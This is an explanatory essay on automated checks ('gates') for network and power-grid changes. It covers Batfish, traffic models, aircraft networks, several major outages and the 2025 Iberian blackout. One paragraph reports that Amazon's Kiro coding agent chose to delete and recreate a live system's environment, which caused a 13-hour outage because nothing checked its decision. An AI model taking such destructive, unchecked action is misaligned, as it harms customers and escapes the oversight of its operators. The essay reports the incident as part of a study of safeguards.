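Header space analysis starts from the forwarding tables, but engineers mostly write configurations, and the routers then build the tables by exchanging route information. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes Batfish, a verifier that can start from the configurations. It reads the proposed configuration of every router and simulates the messages between them until the routes stop changing, which produces the tables that the new configuration would create. Batfish then follows sets of packets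 through these tables and compares the result with the engineers' specification, for example that customers' machines must never reach the computers that control the cloud. If a packet could break the rule, Batfish produces an example.

This gate works and is fast enough for daily use. The largest network in Brown and colleagues' tests had 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes. A laptop could parse the network's configurations, compute the tables and run 100 reachability queries in five minutes.

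Batfish also finds real mistakes. The first Batfish paper, *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, describes tests on two large university networks that found many violations, most of which the operators confirmed as configuration errors. In a later case, an engineer changing a network's connection to its internet provider expected to reconfigure two devices. Batfish showed that this would not work, and after several more attempts the engineer found that ten devices needed changes. Oracle uses Batfish to analyse its cloud networks, and Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba have published verifiers of their own.

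### How the configuration model can be wrong

Most of the modelling errors in Batfish came from router behaviour that manufacturers had never documented. For instance, a configuration may tell a router to filter a neighbour's routes with a rule that nobody has defined, and the manual doesn't specify whether the router then accepts all the routes or none. Differences between versions of router software rarely caused problems, although Batfish's developers had expected them to.

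Brown and colleagues look for errors in Batfish's model by building small laboratory networks, some with deliberately odd configurations, and comparing the real software's behaviour with the model's. They repeat the comparisons daily as Batfish changes. This has greatly reduced the errors, but some may remain. A gate should therefore accept only configuration patterns that engineers have tried in the laboratory.

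Batfish also assumes that routers behave as configured, but router software has bugs. *CrystalNet* (Liu et al., 2017) classified the causes of significant incidents in Microsoft's network over two years. Configuration errors caused 27%, software bugs 36% and hardware failures 29%. A perfect configuration model would therefore have prevented only a minority of these incidents.

Batfish computes the tables from a list of working links and the route announcements from other networks, so an error in either input can make the tables wrong. A certificate based on those inputs also doesn't cover a cable that breaks later. The largest test network has 40,126 links and takes about 200 seconds to simulate, so one laptop would need 93 days to simulate the failure of each link in turn. A thousand machines could do it in a little over two hours, but they would need about five years to simulate the failure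 of every pair of links, because there are about 805 million pairs. Smarter methods avoid much of this work, but operators still have to decide how many simultaneous failures a certificate should cover.

Some networks can also settle into more than one state with the same configuration and links, depending on which router receives a route first. Batfish is designed to compute only one of these states, because engineers want the same answer each time they run it. This is sensible for debugging but risky for a gate, because the real network may settle into a different state. A gate would have to check every possible state or reject configurations that have more than one.

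State error is common too. In most networks, engineers sometimes change a router without going through the usual process, and the verifier then checks a configuration that is no longer in use. Many operators therefore run Batfish repeatedly on the live configurations.

An ambiguous specification can cause just as much trouble. "These machines should reach those machines" might mean that every machine in the first group must reach every machine in the second, or that one connection is enough. Brown and colleagues found that such ambiguities led engineers to use the tool incorrectly.

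### Load and the failure of a good formula

A route may exist but be too crowded to use. Telephone engineers have been calculating this risk since 1917, when the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula for the fraction of calls that find every circuit busy:

B = (A^N / N!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^N/N!)

N is the number of circuits, and A is the offered traffic in erlangs, which is the number of new calls per hour multiplied by their average length in hours. Two hundred calls an hour, lasting three minutes on average, make 10 erlangs. With 15 circuits, about 3.65% of those calls fail to get a circuit, because calls sometimes bunch together. Raising the traffic by a fifth, to 240 calls an hour or 12 erlangs, more than doubles the failure rate, to 8.6%. If an accident tripled the original traffic to 600 calls an hour, 53% of calls would fail.

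The Erlang B formula works for any mixture of long and short calls with the same average length, but it assumes that callers act independently and give up if they can't get through. The first assumption makes the arrivals a Poisson process, in which new calls come at random at a steady average rate. Both assumptions fail after an accident, when many people call for the same reason and keep redialling.

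Engineers applied the Poisson assumption to data networks too, but it was wrong even on ordinary days. Leland, Taqqu, Willinger and Wilson recorded hundreds of millions of packets on office networks at the American research company Bellcore between 1989 and 1992. *On the Self-Similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic* (1994) reported that the traffic came in bursts on every timescale from milliseconds to hours.

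Poisson traffic looks smooth when averaged over a long enough period. The typical fluctuation of the average over m time slots shrinks in proportion to m^(H−1), where H is 0.5 for Poisson traffic and was about 0.8 or higher for the traffic at Bellcore. Averaging over 100 times as many slots makes the fluctuations ten times smaller when H is 0.5, but only 2.5 times smaller when H is 0.8. Busy spells last much longer than a Poisson model predicts, and queues overflow more often.

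In *Wide Area Traffic*, Paxson and Floyd (1995) located the error more precisely by examining 24 recordings of long-distance internet traffic. People started remote logins and file transfers independently enough that the start times behaved much as the Poisson model predicts, with rates that stayed steady within each hour. The packets that followed did not fit the model, because the machines sent data in long bursts. A better estimate of the average traffic would not have corrected this error, because it lay in the model's structure.

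### Aircraft networks that enforce their model

Aircraft designers avoid having to predict network traffic by limiting what each sender may transmit. The Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 carry flight data on AFDX, a form of Ethernet in which every stream of messages has a maximum packet size and a minimum gap between packets. Switches discard anything that breaks these limits, so the traffic stays within the range the model assumes.

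They then calculate the worst delay with a method called network calculus. Suppose that in any period of t seconds the senders can transmit at most b + rt bits, where b is the largest burst and r the long-run rate. The switch may wait up to T seconds before it starts to forward data, and then forwards at least R bits per second. As long as r is no greater than R,

delay ≤ T + b/R

In the worst case, the whole burst arrives at once. The switch waits T seconds, then takes another b/R seconds to clear the burst. Later data can't lengthen the queue, because it arrives no faster than the switch sends it on.

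Suppose 50 streams share a link of 100 megabits per second, and each may send one packet of 4,000 bits every 8 milliseconds. Together they average at most 25 megabits per second. If all 50 send at the same instant, the burst b is 200,000 bits, which the link clears in 2 milliseconds. With an added delay T of 16 microseconds, no packet waits longer than 2.016 milliseconds. Engineers repeat the calculation at every switch along the route with a larger b each time, because packets that queue together can leave closer together than they arrived.

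Airbus used upper bounds on message delay in certifying the A380's network, AFDX. These bounds hold for every pattern of traffic that the switches allow, including patterns nobody has observed, so the network has to keep capacity free for a worst case that may never happen. The bounds also hold only if the switches work, so AFDX sends each message over two separate networks.

Cloud operators also limit traffic, but less thoroughly than AFDX switches, which police every sender, including trusted ones. In May 2026, Microsoft engineers had just restored a faulty AI service when a surge of repeated requests overloaded it again. The requests came from an internal Microsoft service that the company's *Azure status history* (2026) describes as trusted and insufficiently rate-limited.

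### Outages that a configuration model could have caught

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. According to Facebook, an engineer doing routine maintenance issued a command to measure the spare capacity of the network between its data centres. The command instead disconnected all the data centres. Facebook's address servers, which other computers use to find the company's services, are programmed to withdraw from the internet if they lose contact with the data centres, and all of them did.

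A configuration model could have caught this, since losing every backbone link is one of the simplest possible failures. Facebook already ran such commands through an auditing tool meant to block dangerous ones, but a bug in the tool let this one pass.

A faulty check on changes also contributed to two later outages at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In October 2025, Microsoft traced a worldwide outage to "an inadvertent tenant configuration change" (Combs, 2025, *Azure outage*). The company said a software defect had let the change bypass the checks that should have blocked it.

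The outage of 23 July 2026 in Microsoft's West US region began with a planned repair to one optical device. The software that works out which equipment a repair affects had a defect, which expanded the job to every optical device carrying traffic out of a data centre. A safety check was supposed to confirm that at least one of two redundant paths would stay open. According to Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), the check "validated each device individually" rather than the effect of removing them all at once. Traffic in and out of the region stopped for nearly five hours, according to Barua's *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (2026).

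Each approval was correct on its own. With two paths, an operator can safely close either one, but not both. The same mistake could happen without a software defect if several AI agents each asked a gate for permission to close a path. The gate has to check each proposal together with every other change it has approved but not yet confirmed as complete.

An outage at the Canadian operator Rogers on 8 July 2022 left more than 12 million customers without service, many of them for about a day. A review commissioned by Canada's regulator found that staff had removed a filter from some routers during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Without the filter, those routers sent the core routers more routes than they could process, and the core network crashed within minutes.

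A simulation like Batfish's computes which routes each router would receive. A gate could have caught the error by comparing the number of routes with the number the core routers could hold, if somebody had put this limit in the specification. Rogers relied instead on a risk-rating algorithm, which had rated the upgrade as high risk but lowered the rating to low after the earlier phases went well. The success of those phases was poor evidence about the sixth, which changed something different.

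On 8 November 2023, a similar flood of routes reached Australia's Optus from outside its own network. It followed a software upgrade elsewhere in the network of Optus's parent company, Singtel. The number of route changes exceeded a preset safety limit on about 90 Optus routers, which disconnected themselves. The Australian regulator later found that 2,145 people had been unable to call the emergency number. A gate on Optus's own changes could not have prevented this, because Optus had made none. Optus could have used a model that treated outside announcements as a disturbance to predict that one large burst would disconnect all the routers at once.

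On 18 September 2025, 455 emergency calls failed over more than 13 hours during an Optus firewall upgrade. People died in some of those emergencies. An independent review found that engineers had followed the wrong procedure and had not first diverted calls around the equipment. Ordinary calls still worked, so the usual monitoring showed nothing wrong. A model could have revealed the error only if it covered the upgrade steps as well as the finished configuration, and if the specification treated emergency calls separately from other calls.

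### Outages that it would have missed

Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, had an outage in October 2025 that lasted 15 hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft Sees Widespread Azure, M365 Outage Ahead Of Q1 Earnings*. It began with two copies of a program that keeps a database service's internet addresses up to date. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but it ran so slowly that the second copy installed an even newer list before the first applied its own. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one. The second copy deleted the old list as out of date, which left the service with no addresses.

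The fault lay in the order of events, so a model of the two programs' timing could have revealed the danger, but a model of the finished configuration would not have. A much simpler rule, that a working service must never lose its last address, could also have revealed it if applied at the moment of the change. A gate needs to repeat its checks immediately before an action takes effect, because the state may have changed since the approval.

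Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, failed on 18 November 2025. By the company's account, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated visitors. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 entries and crashed when the file exceeded it. Cloudflare sent a new version of the file to its whole network every few minutes, so the fault spread quickly. A routing verifier would have found no problem because every route was correct. Checking the file's length would have caught the problem, but nobody had thought of the file as a configuration that could bring down the network.

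The longest of Microsoft's 2026 failures came from a defect in Windows and involved no mistaken change of this kind. On 12 November, the defect caused the servers that connect people to their email to stop responding. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed it: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. The company considered even this combination to be within normal operating limits. Endicott's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the defect had gone unnoticed for months and that a system meant to contain failures also did not work. Email was down for almost 24 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

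A gate that modelled the servers' capacity would have approved the maintenance and the move of traffic, and that approval would have been correct if the servers had worked as designed. Neither a routing model nor a better traffic forecast would fix this structural error. A load test on the same software, with the same settings and at the same reduced capacity, might have exposed it.

Faulty data about the current state contributed to two other incidents. In February 2026, an automatic security policy blocked public access to storage accounts that needed it. Microsoft blamed a data synchronisation problem in the program that selected the accounts. A month later, while engineers were withdrawing an incompatible update to an AI service, the program that distributes requests between regions received incomplete data on the regions' capacity. It sent too many requests to a few regions although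 others had room, which prolonged the disruption. Both programs applied a reasonable rule to faulty data, so a gate that used the same data would have approved their actions.

### AI agents and the checks on them

Telecommunications companies are beginning to let AI agents do some of this work. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent that looks for problems in the mobile radio network and acts to correct them. *Blue Planet intros AI agents to fight OSS drift* (Blackman, 2026) reports that the supplier Blue Planet introduced agents for network configuration in July 2026. Operations support systems (OSS) are the programs that operators use to run their networks.

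The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system two months earlier. The agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and a tool that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Amazon blamed the engineer's overly broad access permissions, not the AI. Even on that account, nothing checked the agent's decision before it took effect. A rule that an agent may not delete a running service without a second person's approval would have stopped it, and such a rule doesn't require a detailed model of the system.

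A more promising approach uses a verifier's feedback to correct a language model's output. Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, had GPT-4 write router configurations and used Batfish and another checker to find mistakes. Their program turned each error into a new instruction for GPT-4, which tried again. When the task was to translate a configuration from one manufacturer's format into another's, the program issued about ten corrections for every one a person had to write. For a routing policy spread over several routers, the ratio was about six to one.

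GPT-4's first attempts contained many errors, and models have improved greatly since then. But with any model, each new attempt is another chance for an error to get past a flawed verifier. Operators should therefore count the attempts and test the result in an emulator, which runs the real router software on a copy of the network.

AI is also changing networks indirectly, by finding security flaws that people then hurry to patch. During a series of outages in November 2026, a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked failures at banks and the National Security Agency to botched patches (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. However, Walker (2026) pointed out in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the month's outages probably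 had no single cause, and Microsoft's email failure had a different explanation.

Software patches are hard to check with a configuration gate. Batfish can check a new route in minutes because it assumes that the router's software will behave as before, but a patch may change that behaviour. Proofs about the software could eventually help. Until then, if patches arrive faster, operators will have to do more testing or accept more risk.

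### Which actions a gate can approve

The strongest candidates are changes to routes and access rules. A gate can credibly approve them if it reads the live configuration just before acting, includes all other pending changes, and covers a stated number of link failures. It also has to check the intermediate states, because routers don't all switch at the same moment, and a packet that meets a mix of old and new rules may loop even if both configurations are sound. The certificate expires when a configuration, a link or a neighbour's route announcements change. This is tolerable because rechecking takes minutes, or less than a second for a small change.

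A gate can also reasonably approve taking equipment out of service for maintenance, but it needs a model of load too. It can confirm with near certainty that another path exists, but whether that path has enough capacity depends on demand. Operators therefore need a margin above the highest traffic they have recorded, and a way to limit traffic that exceeds that margin. On a network like AFDX, which enforces such limits on every sender, a gate could even certify delays. On the public internet it can give only a probability, which is hard to estimate because traffic comes in bursts.

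The effects of changing a mobile mast's settings, such as its power or antenna angle, are harder to predict, because buildings, weather and moving people all affect radio signals. The changes are also easy to reverse. A gate can allow small adjustments within a range that engineers have tried, one mast at a time, as long as neighbouring masts can still carry emergency calls.

A configuration model can't credibly approve new router software, or changes to the programs that run the network. Operators usually introduce these in stages, starting with a small part of the network, but the early stages only test an update under conditions like their own. The incompatible update of March 2026 reached all its intended regions before Microsoft engineers understood the damage, because the early stages had too few servers to reveal the fault. In April, Microsoft found a defect that had not appeared in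 testing or in the regions that already had the update. Its effects were worst in a region with unusually large groups of data centres. Early stages need to resemble the largest and busiest parts of the network, or some faults may not appear until the last stage.

The gate should also refuse any action that would cut the connection engineers need to undo it. Facebook's engineers had to travel to the data centres because the outage had also cut their remote access. Rogers had the same problem because the network its staff used for repairs depended on the core that had crashed. In July 2026, Microsoft's automatic recovery system tried repeatedly to restore the disconnected devices, but it could reach them only through the connection that was down.

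A good fallback works without that connection. On 30 September 2026, Microsoft was updating pairs of gateways, the devices that link customers' own networks to its cloud. Its software marked the first gateway in a pair as healthy before it had recovered its settings, then moved on to the second, so some customers lost both. Microsoft reported that after about 30 minutes without instructions, the gateways automatically went back to the last working configuration, which each had stored locally, and restored the connection.

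People also need a way to overrule the gate. In March 2025, a network device at Microsoft began to drop packets while engineers were investigating the failure of its partner. The automation's safety checks blocked the removal of the second device from service, according to Microsoft (2025). Engineers had to isolate the faulty part by hand, and connections were restored more than two hours after the trouble began. Keeping the last device on a path in service is normally right, but this one was causing the harm.

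## Electricity grids

Power engineers already run a check similar to one that could certify AI actions. Every few minutes, software in a grid's control room estimates the state of the network, then simulates the loss of each major line, transformer and generator in turn. If any single loss would overload the remaining equipment, operators change the flows in advance. The method is good at predicting where a grid will settle after a fault, but models of the first few seconds after a fault have a much worse record. In April 2025, the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in about 90 seconds, although the Spanish operator's studies for that day had shown no problems.

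### Estimating the state of a grid

High-voltage lines meet at substations, which engineers model as buses. The voltage at each bus rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Engineers describe it by its size and its angle, which is how far the wave at one bus runs ahead of the wave at another. If they know the size and angle at every bus, and which lines are in service, they can calculate the flow on every line.

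Sensors report flows, voltages and switch positions every few seconds, but their readings never agree exactly. A program called a state estimator looks for the set of voltages x that fits them best, by minimising

Σ ((z − h(x)) / σ)²

The sum is over all the readings, where z is a reading, h(x) is the value calculated from physics for voltages x, and σ is the typical error of that meter. Suppose meters show 100 megawatts arriving at a substation, and 60 and 45 leaving it. A substation can't store energy, so at least one reading is wrong. If the meters are equally good, the best fit divides the discrepancy equally among them, with 101.7 arriving and 58.3 and 43.3 leaving. If another meter at the far end of the third line reads 40, the 45 is the reading most likely to be wrong.

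State estimation also continuously tests the model against thousands of measurements. If the model has a wrong value for a line's electrical properties, a mismatch keeps appearing in successive runs, and engineers can trace it. Few other physical systems of this size have models that are checked this way.

The state estimator depends on a correct list of the equipment in service. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Shortly after noon that day, the estimator at MISO, the regional coordinator for the area where the trouble began, stopped giving usable results because its model still showed a tripped line in Indiana as in service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. After colleagues restarted them, a second tripped line, in Ohio, made the results unusable again. The estimator was not fully working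 again until about two minutes before the final cascade. A gate should therefore refuse new actions whenever the estimator fails.

### Surviving the loss of any one component

Given the state, two equations for each bus describe the flows:

P = Σ V V′ (G cos θ + B sin θ)

Q = Σ V V′ (G sin θ − B cos θ)

V is the voltage at the bus and V′ the voltage at another bus connected to it. θ is the difference between their angles, and G and B depend on the line between them. The sum runs over the connected buses and includes a term for the bus itself. P is real power, which lights lamps and turns motors. Q is reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing net work. Real power flows mainly from buses whose angle is ahead to those whose angle is behind. A surplus of reactive power in an area raises the voltage there, and a shortage lowers it.

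The software simulates the loss of a line by deleting it from the equations and solving them again. Suppose power stations send 900 megawatts to a city by two routes. The direct line impedes alternating current half as much as the other route, so it carries 600 megawatts and the other carries 300. In an emergency, the direct line can carry 1,000 and the other 700. Neither is overloaded, but if the direct line trips, all 900 megawatts will move to the other route, so the operator has to limit the total to 700 beforehand. If an AI system proposed 750, the proposal would fail this check, even though both lines would be far below their limits when the action took effect.

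Engineers call this the N-1 criterion because a grid with N components has to keep working with any one of them missing. The software typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with a stake in the findings, paid for the review.

In much of the United States, market software already chooses the cheapest mix of generation about every five minutes and sends instructions to power stations. Its choices are subject to limits that come from contingency analysis. To be fast enough, the software mostly uses simplified equations that leave out reactive power, so operators have to manage voltage separately.

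Contingency analysis has two other limitations. It calculates where the grid would settle after a loss but doesn't check whether the grid would get there. It also tests losses only one at a time, or in pairs that engineers have listed. This assumes that separate components rarely fail together, which is reasonable for storms and worn-out equipment but not for failures that cause one another.

### Forecast errors and reserves

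A schedule for tomorrow depends on a forecast of tomorrow's demand, and operators can measure the forecast's error every day. In monthly reports from 2023 and 2024, Britain's system operator put the average error of its day-ahead forecast at roughly 600 to 800 megawatts, or 2% to 3% of typical demand. Much of the error came from solar panels on roofs and small sites, whose output the operator sees only as lower demand. Large American operators report errors of similar size.

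Forecast errors are several times larger on the worst days. On 23 December 2022, a sudden cold front hit the grid that PJM runs for about 65 million people in the eastern United States. According to PJM's analysis, demand peaked more than 8,000 megawatts above the day-ahead forecast, an error of roughly 6%.

Reserves absorb such errors in stages. When demand exceeds generation, spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls at power stations react within seconds. A central controller then adjusts selected plants every few seconds, and operators bring in slower reserves over the next 10 to 30 minutes. Operators also update the forecast through the day, so the error they must cover shrinks as the forecast hour approaches. Continental Europe shares 3,000 megawatts of the fastest reserve, enough to cover the loss of its two largest generating units at once.

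In December 2022, the forecast error coincided with widespread generator failures. By the next morning, about 46,000 megawatts of PJM's generation, nearly a quarter of the total, had failed because the cold that raised demand had also frozen equipment and interrupted gas supplies. PJM avoided cutting anyone off, partly by paying large customers to use less, but the neighbouring Tennessee Valley Authority had to cut off customers in rotation for the first time in its history. The network equations remained valid throughout, but a gate that treats high demand and generator failures as independent will approve schedules with too little reserve for such days. Planners can learn of this link from the record and include extreme cold as a single disturbance that affects both.

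### When simulations disagree with recordings

In the seconds after a fault, what matters is how fast things change. If a grid that stands alone suddenly loses ΔP megawatts of generation, its frequency starts to fall at a rate of

f ΔP / 2E

where f is the normal frequency and E the energy stored in all the spinning generators. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, puts E at about 57,000 megawatt-seconds for mainland Spain shortly before the blackout. Without its neighbours, Spain would at first have lost 0.44 hertz per second after a loss of 1,000 megawatts.

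This part of the physics is as reliable as the power flow equations. What happens next depends on thousands of automatic controllers, so the accuracy of the prediction depends on how accurately the model describes them.

On the hot afternoon of 10 August 1996, several lines tripped in the western North American grid, and power began to swing back and forth between its north and south. The swings grew until the grid broke into four parts, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Dmitry Kosterev and two colleagues at the Bonneville Power Administration later simulated the event with the standard database that planners used, but in the simulation the swings died away.

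They could reproduce the recordings only after describing the long direct-current link to Los Angeles in more detail, allowing for power stations that did not respond to falling frequency as the database assumed, and representing customers' motors more realistically. The planners' studies had therefore overestimated the stability of the grid. A model adjusted to match one past event may still be wrong, because several different corrections might produce the same curve. Western operators responded by requiring owners to test their generators against the models.

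Since then, the equipment has become harder to model. Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, which are electronic converters whose behaviour depends largely on software. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards, has analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output. The losses totalled nearly 15,000 megawatts, about two-thirds of it between 2020 and 2024 (NERC, 2025).

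A month later, NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) put the total at more than 15,000 megawatts. Planners had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them afterwards in its studies. The failure to reproduce them is more serious, because by then the engineers knew what had triggered each event and had recordings to compare with.

NERC's April report points to one likely reason. It compared the settings that owners reported for 150 solar, wind and battery facilities with those in the models that planners use for whole interconnected grids. Several of these settings control how a plant reacts when the grid's frequency moves away from normal. The droop setting determines how strongly it reacts. With a droop of 5%, a plant changes its output by 20% of its capacity when the frequency changes by 1%. If the model assumes 5% and the real setting is 10%,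 the real plant changes its output by only half as much as the simulation shows.

| Setting | Owner's reported value matches the grid-wide model |
|---|---|
| Frequency response switched on or off | 87% |
| How far frequency must fall before the plant reacts | 35% |
| Strength of response to low frequency (up droop) | 46% |
| Strength of response to high frequency (down droop) | 30% |

These percentages count only matches, so they don't show how far apart the other values were or prove that the model was the wrong one in each case. When owners entered the down droop twice on the same worksheet, once as a field setting and once as model data, the two entries agreed for only 44% of facilities. Many owners had to ask manufacturers or consultants for basic information about their own plants. For a gate, it hardly matters which record is wrong, because the verifier can't determine how the plant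 is set.

This error is mostly in the estimate of the grid's state, although from the control room it looks like an error in the physical model. A plant's settings are part of that state, like the position of a switch, but no sensor sends them to the state estimator.

### New rules for generators and data centres

In February 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved five new modelling standards. The *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) distinguishes verification, which compares a model's structure and settings with the documents for the real equipment, from validation, which compares the model's results with measurements. Planners have to compare their system models with real behaviour at least once every 24 months, both for steady flows and for a local disturbance.

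Equipment that runs on software can change a lot in two years. In a May 2025 alert, NERC warned plant owners that an update can reset control settings to factory values. A gate could then rely on a properly validated model that had stopped matching the plant the week before.

The standards also exempt owners of existing plants from supplying the most detailed models, which simulate the electrical waves themselves, if the manufacturer no longer supports them. Six American grid operators objected that planners would then be unable to assess the reliability of grids with many inverters. NERC replied that owners could build such models only by deliberately stressing their plants, which could endanger the grid. FERC sided with NERC and noted that planners could use generic models for these plants. The decision is reasonable, but a verifier can learn little from a generic model about how a particular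 plant will behave under unusual stress.

Large customers now present the same problem. In July 2024, a series of faults on one line in Virginia led data centres to switch about 1,500 megawatts of demand to their own backup supplies almost at once. Their protective equipment counted the repeated voltage dips and disconnected them from the grid. Planners' models did not show this behaviour. A sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage, and operators have less experience with it than with a loss of generation.

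NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued that May, reports that grid companies generally lacked adequate processes for dealing with computational loads, which include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. NERC asks planners to model the computers separately from the cooling, find out which protective settings could disconnect a site, and update the model when the site changes its use. It also asks grid companies to install recorders, which are needed to check the models. Companies had to report their progress by August, but the actions themselves are voluntary.

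### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated for almost a year. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

Spain was exporting about 5,000 megawatts on a sunny spring day. In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. The first, at 0.63 hertz, came from a converter-based plant in southern Spain. The second, at 0.2 hertz, was a familiar pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other. Operators followed an agreed procedure of reducing exports and reconnecting lines that had been out of service, and the swings stopped.

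The operators had connected more lines and reduced the load on those already connected. Both measures also raised the voltage, because a lightly loaded high-voltage line adds reactive power to the grid. A line produces reactive power whenever it is connected and consumes more of it as its load increases.

To absorb surplus reactive power, Spain relied partly on shunt reactors, large coils that staff switched in and out by hand, and partly on conventional power stations, which are supposed to absorb more as the voltage rises. Wind and solar farms had to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that, at a typical setting, a 500-megawatt fall in these farms' output reduces the reactive power they absorb by about 100 megavars.

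A fall of about that size occurred between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, as large renewable plants reduced their output. Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 megawatts, for reasons the panel could not establish, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The voltage rose, and at 12:32:57 protective equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada. The transformer had been carrying 355 megawatts from generators that were also absorbing 165 megavars.

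One such loss can lead to others because it raises the voltage nearby. The fractional rise is roughly the lost absorption divided by the short-circuit power, a measure of how strongly the surrounding grid holds its voltage. If the short-circuit power is 10,000 megavolt-amperes, losing 165 megavars raises the voltage by about 1.65%, or nearly 7 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt line. With half the short-circuit power, the rise is over 13 kilovolts. If the rise takes a neighbouring plant past its own cut-off, that plant disconnects and its absorption is lost too.

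Nineteen seconds after the loss at Granada, 727 megawatts of generation disconnected near Badajoz. Over the next two seconds or so, another 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces. By 12:33:19, the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current links with France disconnected.

### Why the security checks missed it

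Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the 400-kilovolt grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, as Albustami and Taha note from the panel's report. That is below 420, the normal upper limit in most of Europe, and below the 435 that Spain allowed. This voltage would have passed a contingency analysis of the transmission grid.

Protective relays at many wind and solar plants respond to the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, which can be too high while the transmission voltage is normal. Standard contingency analysis does not include these relays. This is a structural error, but the operator did not have the data needed to correct it. Many of the relays had settings that broke the rules or did not match what the grid needed. Some disconnected plants instantly, although a short delay would have let a brief voltage peak pass.

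Even correct settings would have left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts, and in places none, between the highest permitted operating voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Spain's transmission voltage was allowed to reach 435 kilovolts, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

Operators also could not monitor rooftop solar. They saw only that demand on the local grids had risen by about 317 megawatts. According to Power Magazine, the panel investigating the blackout found evidence that rising voltage had disconnected these small systems, using data that two inverter manufacturers supplied afterwards. The panel had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies, and some was still missing when it published its first report, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

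Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, explained in its June 2025 account that its daily calculations assumed generators would meet their obligations. The panel found that several large conventional generators had met the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules did not penalise them for this. The calculations therefore assumed more voltage control than the grid actually had.

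After the panel's final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) stressed that all its analyses had shown the grid meeting the security criteria. It added that the rules protect against one failure (the N-1 criterion), while at least nine generators had disconnected incorrectly. Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in this argument, but its description of what N-1 covers is fair. The argument is still a poor defence of using N-1 to approve actions, because each of the nine losses made the next more likely, through relays that the analysis left out.

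Spain's planning rules also require the grid to survive the loss of 3,000 megawatts after a short circuit. The grid collapsed after losing much less, 1,635 megawatts in the first three events by Rouco's count. A short circuit lowers voltage, so passing that test is weak evidence that a grid can survive a loss when its voltage is already too high.

There had been warnings on 22 and 24 April, when voltages in parts of Spain moved by tens of kilovolts within minutes. In slides for a Cambridge seminar, Bialek (2026) points out that the rise on 28 April was not itself unexpected, and blames the slow and inadequate response. At 12:32, only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was in service. Staff had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pulled the voltage down. In the last 38 seconds, no manual action could have been fast enough, and contingency software that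 runs every five minutes would probably not have run at all.

### What later simulations could reproduce

Several groups have since simulated the collapse, with consistent results about the physics. Simulations for the panel showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning mass would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with the rest of Europe's, despite early speculation that a lack of it caused the collapse.

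The disputes are about who should have provided the missing capacity. Red Eléctrica emphasises simulations by other panel members in which conventional generators obey the rules and the blackout does not happen. Rouco, whose work Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned, rebuilt the state of the grid at 12:30 and calculated how much generation the south could lose before the voltage became uncontrollable. At one substation near Seville, the limit was 1,268 megawatts. It would have been 2,758 megawatts with the power stations that ran two days later, including five gas plants in Andalusia, and 2,964 megawatts without the line and reactor switching between 12:00 and 12:30.

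These claims are compatible. Generators could have absorbed more, and the operator could have scheduled more of them. Each side simulated the change that somebody else should have made. Rouco's last figure also ignores the swings that the operators had connected the lines to stop. If they had left the lines open, they would have had to stop the swings another way. A gate that checked each danger separately would also miss this trade-off, because it would approve connecting the lines to stop the swings without accounting for the harmful effect on voltage.

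Rouco's simulation took the plant disconnections as input from the known sequence of events and reproduced the rising voltage. Predicting which plants would disconnect, and when, is harder and requires the relay settings.

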